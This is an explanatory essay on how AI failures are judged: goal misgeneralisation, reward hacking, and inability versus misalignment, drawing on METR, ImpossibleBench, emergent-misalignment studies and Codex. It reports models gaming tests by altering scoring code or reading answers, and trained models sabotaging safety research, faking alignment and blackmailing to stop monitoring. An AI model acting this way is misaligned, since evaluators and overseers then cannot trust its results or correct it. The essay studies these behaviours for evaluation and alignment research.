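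This is the better version of the training view, but it relies on more than what happened in training. A second version of CoinRun could have code that rewards the agent for reaching the far right of a level and does not check for a coin. In every training level, it would give the same reward at the same moment as the original. An agent trained on it from the same random starting point as the original agent would end up with identical weights, yet ignoring a displaced coin would be a failure for the original agent and a success for the second. The difference lies in what the code would have done in levels that never occurred, which is a fact about the training set-up and not simply about the designers' wishes. If the designers had written the second version by accident, while wanting an agent that collects coins, the causal view would still judge the agent by the faulty code.

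The mislabelled images are a harder case for this view. Under the fixed scheme, an image's visible subject determined its new label, and the experimenters then added faint patterns to match. A classifier trained on those images should call an ordinary dog a cat if the cause of the labels sets the standard, but a dog if the patterns that shaped its weights do. Both rules fit the training set, so the experimenters had to supply the standard themselves. They used test photographs with ordinary labels, which is the only reason answers based on the patterns count as correct in the 43.7% figure.

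The designers' purpose can settle some of these cases easily. Someone who builds an animal classifier wants it to recognise a panda whether or not anyone has tampered with the picture, even if they didn't think of tampering in advance. The purpose behind CoinRun is slightly less clear. The goal in the original description is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level", which, taken literally, does not cover a coin anywhere else. Still, only the coin brought a reward, and Langosco and colleagues explicitly made collecting it the intended objective of their experiment.

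Another of their experiments shows how a designer's purpose can fail to determine which behaviour is correct. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Excluding runs in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Langosco and colleagues say only that this is goal misgeneralisation *if* the agent was meant to collect lines rather than gems. A designer who wanted yellow things would be satisfied with it. A designer who had never thought about colour and shape separately may have had no intention that covers the choice. Such a designer can decide now that the agent should seek lines and add red lines to the training mazes, but that would set a standard for future agents without showing that this one had chosen wrongly.

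## When reward is earned without doing the intended task

In the CoinRun training levels, the reward matched what the designers wanted, and the agents' fault appeared only when the coin moved. In other cases, the unwanted behaviour earns more reward than the intended behaviour during training, so more training of the same kind makes the problem worse. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward or test score without doing the task that the reward was meant to measure.

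### A boat that left the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting three targets that kept reappearing. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and still scored on average 20% more than human players.

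Circling earned the agent more points than it could have got by completing the course normally. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a *shaping reward*, which rewards an agent for steps towards a goal to make learning easier, and notes that in this game the points changed which behaviour was optimal.

Someone who takes the standard from training therefore has to count the boat's circling as a success. In CoinRun, the reward for running right came from the coin, but the reward for circling the lagoon came only from the targets. Inverse reward design would not have caught the problem either, because it assumes that the written reward works well in the environment the designers had in mind, and the boat was in that environment. The only basis for calling the circling a failure is that people wanted the boat to race.

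### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. A *policy*, written π, is a rule for choosing actions in every situation, and J(π) is the total reward that it can expect to earn. Two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

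J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Suppose J₁ measures a policy's performance under the written reward, and J₂ measures its performance under the reward the designers care about. If switching from policy π to policy π′ raises J₁ but lowers J₂, the switch looks like an improvement under the written reward but makes the result worse for the designers.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1, but the written reward gives 1 for the attic and 0 for each of the other rooms.

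| Policy | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |

The attic policy scores higher on the written reward but lower on the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. Suppose the owner now adds 1 to the written reward for cleaning the bedroom. If the robot either definitely cleans a room or definitely doesn't, the pair is no longer hackable. Any policy that scores higher on the written reward now does so by at least 1, and the kitchen, which the written reward leaves out, is worth at most 1, so that policy can't score lower on the true reward.

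The problem returns if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has an expected value of 0.5 under both rewards. A policy that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 under the written reward and 1 under the true one, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is allowed, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

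Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, since training may never find the policies on which the two rewards disagree. They also call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts policies that do badly by the written reward and well by the true one, which training is unlikely to find. They remark that an agent learning to wash dishes probably won't solve climate change. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues give a less strict definition. It considers only written rewards that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it counts such a reward as hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse, by the true reward, than the reference policy. The boat would fit this definition if ordinary racing were the reference policy and boats that got further around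 the course tended to hit more targets.

Skalse and colleagues' definition is symmetric between the two rewards, so it can show that they disagree but not which one is mistaken. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition treats the two differently, but only because it takes one of them as the true reward from the outset. Someone therefore has to say which reward expresses what they wanted before a disagreement can be called "hacking".

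### Language models and their graders

The boat agent had no general knowledge of races, so ignorance of what people wanted could explain its behaviour. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, argues that this explanation no longer works for leading language models. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that several raised their scores on METR's tasks by altering the scoring code, obtaining the answer used to check their work, or exploiting other loopholes.

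Most of the evidence concerns o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on METR's HCAST tasks, and eventually in every run of one task in METR's RE-Bench set. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, perhaps because o3 could see the whole scoring function, though the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. After o3 planned to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". Telling o3 not to cheat made hardly any difference on the task where METR tried this, and it still cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the task would help scientists with real-world research. METR pays people for high scores on its tasks, and it knows of only one person who cheated in a comparable way.

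METR adds in a footnote that "reward hacking" is a loose term for this, because the models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. It infers that they learned to cheat in training, where cheating was presumably rewarded, and that the habit carried over to similar tasks. The inference is plausible, but METR did not observe the training. By METR's account, its tests show how a model generalises from past rewards, as the test with the displaced coin did.

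Reviewers of such runs have to decide case by case what counts as cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most of those decisions by making honest success impossible. It takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and alters the tests to contradict the written description. For example, if the description implies that a function should return 2 for some input, the altered test may require 3. A model can pass only by violating the description, so the ideal score is 0%. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in a set built from repairs to real software, but only 2.9% in a similar set of self-contained problems.

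The wording of the instructions had a large effect. In one set of self-contained problems, the tests contradicted both the description and each other. The loosest prompt asked the model to follow the description *and* pass all the tests. No program could do both honestly. A model that passed had still done half of what it was asked, so "cheating" is a harsh word for that. But when Zhong and colleagues dropped the request to pass the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still passed more than 85% of the time. Under the strictest prompt, which told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, GPT-5's pass rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%.

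Instructions reduced cheating much more here than in METR's experiment with o3, possibly because the strictest prompt from Zhong and colleagues gave the model something else to do when it couldn't pass. METR's prompts only told the model to avoid cheating or to solve the task as intended. Consistent with this, when Zhong and colleagues let models hand a faulty task to a human during the repairs to real software, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less.

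### What else the model learns

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may also pick up other habits. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, describe *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study that Anthropic researchers published in November 2025. Models that learned to hack the rewards in programming tasks during reinforcement learning went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and fake agreement with their training, though nobody had rewarded them for these other behaviors.

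Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, included hints about how to get round the tests, and rewarded it for passing them. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so in nearly every attempt. Jose and Stastny then put the models in other scenarios, including one where a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it, and another where it could fabricate a colleague's breach of the rules. Scores for misaligned behaviour rose as models began to hack, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack.

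The task designers did not want blackmail, and training did not reward it. Jose and Stastny presume that the model had already learned to link reward hacking with wider misconduct from its pretraining text. To test whether such links can affect what a model learns, they created a new one. They trained a model on about 19,000 artificial documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, then taught it to hack. Afterward, it cited consequences more often when answering ethical questions. Learning to hack did not have this effect on a model that had not seen the documents.

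### Permission to cheat

Developers who can't repair a faulty reward can try changing the instructions instead. In *inoculation prompting*, the training prompts explicitly request or permit the unwanted behaviour, and people later use the model with ordinary prompts. The aim is for the model to learn to misbehave only when told to.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this with supervised learning. In one experiment, every training example was a program written to pass the one visible test without solving the problem. Some models trained on these programs with an ordinary request, and others with an inoculation prompt, which instructed them to write code that passes the given test and fails on most other inputs. When both later received an ordinary request, the inoculated models cheated less and wrote more correct programs. With two of the four inoculation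 prompts, they outperformed the original model, although they had trained only on cheating solutions. Instructions unrelated to cheating, such as one not to write in a particular programming language, worked much worse.

Inoculation may work partly because it lowers the loss on cheating solutions. Suppose that a model initially gives a cheating solution a probability of 1% under an ordinary prompt and 60% when asked to cheat. The loss on that solution is 4.6 in the first case and 0.51 in the second, which leaves training much less to correct. Wichers and colleagues generally found that the prompts that drew out the bad behaviour most strongly before training were the best at preventing it afterwards. But in the experiment with the cheating programs, inoculation worked even though none of the prompts made the original model cheat.

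The evidence on inoculation in reinforcement learning is mixed. Jose and Stastny told their model during training that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour. The model still learned to hack, but its scores for wider misalignment were very similar to those of models that never learned to hack. They note that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

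The supervised experiments come close to directly testing whether the stated task, and not the reward alone, shapes what a model learns. The models were trained on the same solutions and differed only in the instruction that came with them, and the instruction's relevance affected what they learned. The outputs that training reinforced were therefore not enough to predict what these models would learn.

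Someone who thinks the training objective sets the standard for correct performance can accept all of this. The loss scores an output *given an input*, and the instruction is part of the input. On this view, one model learned to cheat when asked and the other to cheat unasked, so their training differed and they should be judged by different standards. That reply seems right. The experiments refute the narrower claim that the rewarded behaviour alone determines what a model learns. They don't support using the designers' purpose as the standard either, because the designers wanted working code in both cases, and in one of them they wrote an instruction asking for the opposite.

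The inoculated examples are also ambiguous, like the levels with the coin at the end, because they fit both the rule "cheat when asked" and the rule "always cheat". This time the model tends towards the rule its designers prefer, but doesn't follow it exactly. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. A model that had simply learned to misbehave when permitted should not do so when forbidden. These models seem to have responded partly to the form of the instruction, not only to its meaning. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the models learned from their own outputs or from examples with written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues used supervised learning, and reinforcement learning may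 give different results.

The effect of permission also seems to depend on where the model encounters it. Before a model learned to reward hack, Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had received no permission. The experiment used one model at a modest scale, and Jose and Stastny suggest that more documents, or better ones, might work. The result is still a reason not to treat a model's description of acceptable behaviour as a guide to what further training will teach it.

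### One model and three scores

An evaluator who catches a model cheating has to decide how to score the run, and that decision can greatly affect the result. METR faced this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

A time horizon describes a model's ability by how long tasks take people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR records how often the model completes each task and estimates the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that the horizon does not measure how long the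 model can keep running.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It completes three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 3 out of 10, and its horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If the evaluator discards the four cheating runs, the rate is 3 out of 6, and the horizon is exactly 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7 out of 10, and the horizon is longer than 16 hours.

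METR (2026) defines cheating on its tasks as improving a score by exploiting bugs or using strategies the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software set-up. Three ways of scoring those runs gave very different results.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
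| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. The result depends on which runs it recognises as cheating, and it believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A figure above 270 hours is also far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable answers. From other benchmark results and the long-term trend, METR concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of its leading rivals. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.)

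Whether cheating counts as failure or success also changes what the score measures. If it counts as failure, the score measures how often the model does the task as set, which depends on both its skill and its tendency to follow the rules. This can understate the model's capacity, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the model gets the scoring program to register a pass.

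Harding and Sharadin's analysis supports discarding the runs, because a model that extracts the expected answer isn't attempting the task. Their warning about small numbers of attempts applies here, because METR had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks, and the top of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The estimate may also be too high if a model tends to cheat where it would otherwise fail, because discarding those runs removes what would have been failures.

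### Correct answers that fail

A score can also be too low because the tests reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which developers had widely used to measure progress in programming. The benchmark contains 500 problems from open-source software. For each problem, the model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether the change passes.

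OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't. One set of tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality the description didn't cover. One description covered a single fault, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

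About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If they were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, a flawless programmer would score at most 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave little room for honest improvement. But models sometimes had such knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI judged almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it drew on the software's release notes to identify an option that the tests required but the description did not. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. A pass on such problems could be better evidence of what a model had seen in training than of how well it programs.

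OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates from a similar audit that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken too. Some of these have the opposite fault, with tests that check so little that an incomplete repair can pass.

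### How far the evaluator's authority goes

If the test determines what counts as success, the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol could all be accurate, each for a different success condition. It would then be a mistake to ask which one is the model's *real* time horizon.

The audits are hard to reconcile with that view. If the tests defined success, a repair that used another function name would have been wrong because it failed them, but the engineers concluded that the test was wrong. They had asked whether the repair did what the description required, which is a question of construct validity, and they could not have asked it if success meant only passing the tests. Raymond Turner decides which of two things has authority by looking at which one people change when they conflict. His criterion supports the same conclusion, because OpenAI dropped the benchmark and kept its idea of good programming.

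Someone who favours the evaluator's standard can adopt a more defensible position, that the evaluator, not the test, decides what counts as correct performance. Zhong and colleagues wrote tests that a good programmer should fail, but the tests alone don't show this, because it depends on what the evaluators were trying to find out. Likewise, a security team that wanted to know how well GPT-5.6 Sol finds weaknesses in a test environment could correctly count some of METR's cheating runs as successes.

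But evaluators who have chosen what to measure can still be wrong about whether they are measuring it. If METR counted the same runs as successes, its result would no longer measure how well the model completes software tasks within the rules. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when a prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled the code. An evaluator who used only the standard questions to find out whether the model was safe would have got the wrong answer by their own standard.

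Even when a task's purpose is clear, it can be hard to decide whether a model's behavior counts as reward hacking. On one of METR's tasks, o3 often wrote code to read answers that it wrongly assumed were available. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, though it admitted that trying to read answers that don't exist may not be cheating. On another task, models used operations that the instructions forbade, and often scored very well. METR left that task out of one of its counts of reward hacking because it couldn't tell whether the models were exploiting a weak scorer or had lost track of the rule.

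## Inability, malfunction or misalignment: naming a failure under each standard

A model that breaks a rule may have lost track of it, or it may be able to follow the rule but do something else. These failures call for different remedies, and people usually choose among three diagnoses. *Inability* means the model doesn't reliably do the task under any suitable conditions. *Malfunction* means the model is broken and falls short of what it should do. *Misalignment* means the model can do what someone wants but does something else.

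Calling a failure an inability, a malfunction or a misalignment requires a success condition. The chess program that output the blunder predicts average players perfectly, so it lacks an ability only relative to some other task, such as strong play. It malfunctioned only if it was supposed to play well, and it is misaligned only if someone wanted a sound move that it could have supplied. None of these labels applies when a coach uses the same weights to predict which mistakes pupils will make.

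### Codex and the buggy prompts

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) presented Codex, an OpenAI model with up to 12 billion parameters. They trained it to predict the next token in 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub and tested it on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Each problem describes a function in words, and a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests, 7.7 per problem on average. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each.

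Some of its failures looked like inability. Chen and colleagues built tasks by chaining simple steps, such as converting text to lowercase and removing every third character. Each extra step cut the success rate by a factor of roughly two to three. At a factor of 2.5, five extra steps would divide it by about 100. They remark that a human programmer who can chain two steps should be able to chain any number.

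In another experiment, Chen and colleagues took 30 problems and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each. One of these functions should list the planets between two given planets. It works if the planet nearer the sun comes first, but given Earth and then Mercury, it returns nothing instead of Venus. The researchers then tested Codex on 158 problems, with three correctly solved examples, three buggy ones or no examples before each problem. Some prompts also included a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

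Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The comment helped a little but did not close the gap. Even with no examples in the prompt, Codex did significantly worse than after correct ones.

### Why a bug can be a good prediction

People who have just written three faulty functions are more likely than others to write another. The ideal predictor matches the frequencies in its data, so it should give bugs a higher probability after buggy code.

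Suppose half of the files on GitHub come from careful programmers, who get 10% of their functions wrong, and half from careless ones, who get 60% wrong. After three buggy functions, the probability that the author is careless is 0.6³/(0.6³ + 0.1³), or 99.5%, and the next function has about a 60% chance of containing a bug. After three correct functions, the probability that the author is careless is 0.4³/(0.4³ + 0.9³), or 8%, and the chance of a bug is 14%. Without any examples, the chance of a bug is 35%. An ideal predictor would therefore write the best code after correct examples, worse code after none and the worst after buggy ones, as Codex did. The comment would help only to the extent that real files with such comments contain better code.

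By the prediction standard, a model that always wrote correct code after buggy examples would be making a mistake. Chen and colleagues accept this account of the cause. They think Codex is better described as "trying" (their quotation marks) to continue the prompt than to help the user. They expect such a model to continue insecure code with insecure code whether or not it can write secure code.

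### When it counts as misalignment

Chen and colleagues nevertheless call the result an alignment failure, because of what the user wanted and what they believe Codex could have done. They count a model as *capable* of a task if it has the capacity to do it, even a latent one. Either of these conditions is enough:

- People can get the model to do the task by changing the prompt, by fine-tuning it on far less data than its original training used, by altering its internals, or by some other technique that draws on capabilities it already has instead of adding new ones.
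- The model is capable of some other task that it could not do without doing this one.

A model is *intent misaligned* if it gives one output where the user would prefer another and it meets two conditions, which this report calls the *ability condition* and the *recognition condition*. The ability condition is that the model is capable of giving the preferred output. The recognition condition is that it is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants one output from situations where the user wants the other.

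For Codex, the preferred output is correct code. Chen and colleagues infer that Codex met the ability condition from its lower rate of bugs after good examples. For the recognition condition, they assume that Codex could detect the instruction to write correct code after a little fine-tuning. That assumption is plausible, but half of the diagnosis depends on it. The evidence of recognition is more direct for o3, which could recognise on one of METR's tasks that its plan to cheat went against the user's intention.

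Under this definition, the standard is what the user wants. The same buggy function would be a success if a teacher wanted examples of beginners' bugs for a class.

Separating misalignment from inability is useful partly for practical reasons. Better training should reduce inability, but Chen and colleagues expected misalignment to persist and perhaps get worse with more data and larger models, because a better predictor makes better use of evidence that an author is careless.

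Chen and colleagues cite the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2018 separated *intent alignment* from competence. He calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is still aligned if he honestly believed she liked apples. Learning more about her tastes would make him better at his job but not more aligned. Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone can say what a model like Codex intends, so they replace intention with conditions an experimenter can look for.

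The replacement changes how some failures are classified. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers correctly 99 times out of 100. The user wants the right sum every time, and the model can produce it and can recognise that the user wants it. By the conditions above, the one error is misalignment, whereas Christiano would presumably call it a lapse in competence. Chen and colleagues admit that their definition has problems, and this is a serious one, because the definition classifies every occasional error by a capable model as misalignment.

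Unlike the adder's errors, Codex's errors follow a pattern. The quality of earlier examples has no bearing on what the next function should do, but it strongly affects what a careless author would write next. An output that changes with that quality therefore looks like an attempt to continue the file, by the same reasoning as in the perturbation test for addition. Such evidence supports the diagnosis better than the two conditions do on their own.

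### Proving an unused ability

Buggy examples might have made Codex unable to write good code *after prompts like these*, and its success after other prompts does not rule this out. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely to be a large factor, since GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bug, such as counting one item too few. The growing gap is weaker evidence than it seems. A Codex model with 300 million parameters solved only 13.2% of HumanEval problems in the ordinary test, so its success rate had much less room to fall than the largest model's. If buggy examples cut every model's success rate by the same proportion, the gap in percentage points would still grow with size.

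*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested a harder case, where the potential bug was in the program the model had to finish. The table gives the range of success rates for four models with 350 million to 6 billion parameters, each given one attempt per problem.

| Test set | Correct partial program | Partial program with a potential bug | No partial program |
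|---|---|---|---|
| buggy-HumanEval | 41.1–54.9% | 0.5–3.1% | 3.9–9.3% |
| buggy-FixEval | 24.1–37.8% | 1.2–4.3% | 2.9–8.6% |

Most of the fall from about half to almost nothing is not evidence of an unused ability. A correct partial program already contains part of the solution, and none of these models solved even 10% of the problems from the description alone. The study's conjecture is that the models overlook small changes in the code or fall back on common patterns, and that they fail to work around a bug because good code rarely contains examples of this. That sounds more like inability. Only the last few points of the fall fit the diagnosis that Chen and colleagues gave, since the models could do without the faulty start and would have done better to disregard it.

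A model can also reproduce a bug from its training data when the prompt contains none. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) describes GPT-3.5 completing a piece of real software with the same faulty line that the software's programmers had once written there. Training data often contain both a bug and its later correction. The faulty line is the better prediction if it is more common than the correction in that context. If the correction is more common, the faulty line is an error by the prediction standard too. All these models are old, and the results don't show how often today's heavily post-trained coding models do the same.

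Even when researchers bring out an ability, the result can be hard to interpret. On one HumanEval problem, a single attempt by Codex had a 0.5% chance of passing. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. A programmer would need automatic tests to tell which of the 100 candidate programs was right, so it is debatable whether the ability belongs to Codex or to Codex together with the tests.

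Fine-tuning raises a similar doubt. Extra training gave BERT a near-perfect HANS score, but its failures on some sentence types omitted from that training suggest that the training taught it something new rather than revealing a latent ability. Chen and colleagues rightly exclude techniques that add capabilities, but applying that exclusion requires knowing beforehand what the model could do.

Their other test for capability infers that a model can do one task from its success at a second task that requires the first, and it is no easier to apply. For example, a model given a buggy program could produce a working one without finding the bug, by ignoring the program and writing a new one from the description. Without looking inside the model, an evaluator can rarely be sure that one task requires another.

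### Can weights break?

Codex's buggy code might instead suggest that something in the model is broken. Floridi and colleagues distinguish two ways an artefact can malfunction. It *dysfunctions* if it is less reliable or effective than one can justifiably expect of its type, like a cracked windscreen wiper that leaves streaks. It *misfunctions* if it does its job but has a harmful side effect that normal examples of its type don't have, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats.

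Both judgements compare an item with others of its type, so Floridi and colleagues trace software faults to design or hardware, not to the copies themselves. If someone writes a program that adds two numbers when it was meant to multiply them, every copy adds perfectly. Floridi and colleagues say a whole type of software can misfunction only in a loose sense, when it has a side effect that another product doing the same job lacks. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, similarly recognises only hardware problems and programming errors.

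The argument also applies to copies of a finished model. Ten thousand copies of Codex with the same weights would add bugs to buggy code at the same rate, so none would be defective compared with the others, as a cracked wiper is. If a damaged disk changed the weights of one copy, Floridi and colleagues would blame the disk for any resulting failure.

However, Codex's weights, unlike the adding program, were not written by a person. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) therefore extends the account, arguing that a trained model has no functional specification of its own and should be considered together with its training data and the program that trains it. Errors in the data or the training program then count as design errors of the whole system. For anyone who wanted a helpful coding assistant, the faulty code in Codex's training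 data would be such an error.

A design error is harder to find when two training runs use the same data and program but start from different random weights. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021) notes that among models with equal scores on standard tests, one may treat social groups less equally than the others or rely more on irrelevant information. Suppose nine runs produce sound models and a tenth produces one that relies on irrelevant information. If the type is the training recipe, the tenth model is less reliable than one can justifiably expect of its type, which is how Floridi and colleagues define dysfunction. Its defect is like an air bubble in a metal casting. Their definition leaves the choice of type open, so their conclusion holds for copies of one model but not for separate models trained from one recipe.

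De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject the conclusion even for ordinary software. They argue that it assumes engineers have complete control over a machine's behaviour through a self-contained program. Modern software is too complex for anyone to find every fault, and many other people's work affects how it runs, so it can perform badly without a hardware failure or a design error. Buda and colleagues agree with this criticism but object that the alternative sometimes moves the blame to other engineers. In one case, an update to the game *EVE Online* stopped thousands of computers from starting because one of its files had the same name as a file that Windows needs at start-up. Buda and colleagues read de Haas and Houkes as faulting the engineers of Windows for not blocking the harmful request.

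Under the training standard, a model can count as malfunctioning without being compared with other copies. If Codex misclassified a careful author's file as a careless author's and added a bug, its weights would have failed at the kind of prediction they were trained to make. The bugs Codex wrote after three buggy examples are not failures of that kind.

### One program under three standards

Suppose Codex, after three buggy examples, writes a function that should add up a list of wages but leaves out the last wage. The table compares the verdicts on this function.

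| Standard | Is it an error? | Where the fault lies | What repair follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: predict how such a file continues | No, if authors of such files make such bugs as often as the model's probabilities imply | Nowhere; if the probabilities are wrong, in the learning | None; if the probabilities are wrong, better training on the same kind of code |
| Intention: give programmers working code | Yes | In the choice of objective or data, if the model could have written working code | Filter or label poor code, fine-tune on good code, or reward correct answers |
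| Evaluation: pass the tests | Yes, if a test depends on the last wage | The score alone doesn't settle it | Check the tests and try other prompts before changing the model |

Under the intention standard, the diagnosis still depends on what Codex could have done. If no suitable prompt could have led it to write the function correctly, the problem is inability, and a more capable model might solve it. If one could have, the designers need to change what training reinforces. Chen and colleagues suggest the repairs listed in the table for this case. Google Research's account of underspecification describes the underlying problem as a gap between the requirements people have in mind and those that training enforces. Here, people wanted code that works, but next-token prediction did not enforce that requirement.

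The evaluation result depends on details that have little to do with the model. A test with wages of 100, 200 and 300 exposes the bug, but one whose last wage is zero does not.

### A standard for each purpose

One response to the table is to accept every row. *Pluralism* here is the view that prediction, accountability and measurement each need their own standard. To forecast a model's behaviour, a pluralist considers what training rewarded. To decide who must answer for an unpaid employee, the pluralist asks what the developers offered the model for. To compare models, the pluralist chooses a success condition and keeps to it.

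Each standard is useful where the others are not. The training objective led Chen and colleagues to expect a model to write buggy code when its prompt contained buggy code. The aim of providing working code would not have led them to predict this. But that aim is the more useful standard for a customer with a faulty payroll program, who isn't helped by learning that the bug was typical of code on GitHub. In measurement, METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are compatible once each is reported with its scoring rule.

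Prediction largely does not need a standard of correctness. Meteorologists forecast rain without thinking that clouds *ought* to rain, and for their prediction Chen and colleagues needed only facts about how Codex learned. The training standard has a narrower use in finding faults in the learning itself. If careless authors make a bug 60% of the time, a model that gives the bug a probability of 90% has an error for more training of the same kind to correct, while a model that gives it 60% does not.

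A more damaging objection is that pluralism leaves disputes over fault unsettled. The developer of the payroll assistant may say the model did what its training taught it and the customer's own code was full of bugs. The customer replies that the company sold a programming assistant. A pluralist can reply that this is a question of accountability, so the model should be judged by its advertised purpose and the training objective is no excuse. That settles the payroll dispute, but it doesn't help when the parties disagree about the purpose itself, as the owners and viewers of a video recommender might. De Haas and Houkes think questions about what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it generally have no single, clear answer.

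If they are right, the lack of an answer is not a flaw in pluralism, and a theory on which a single party is always at fault would be false. Courts can still decide cases using contracts and rules about the burden of proof. But this defence implies that people who have to apportion blame need guidance that pluralism doesn't provide.

Buda and colleagues offer a *pragmatic* account that combines the standards. A system is correct when the demands of everyone involved, including designers, programmers, owners, policymakers and end users, converge. An unforeseen use counts as a miscomputation only if the specification explicitly forbids it. They describe Tatsuo Horiuchi, a retired man in Japan who made paintings with Excel's drawing tools. Nobody had planned or forbidden this use, and Excel's developers later promoted his technique. The account explains well how an artefact gains a new purpose,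 but when demands conflict, it leaves the disagreement unresolved until someone revises the specification.

Pluralism also makes it easy to choose a standard after seeing the results. A developer could advertise a model by its highest score and defend its failures by pointing to its training objective. Announcing the standard beforehand would guard against this, but someone would still have to choose it.

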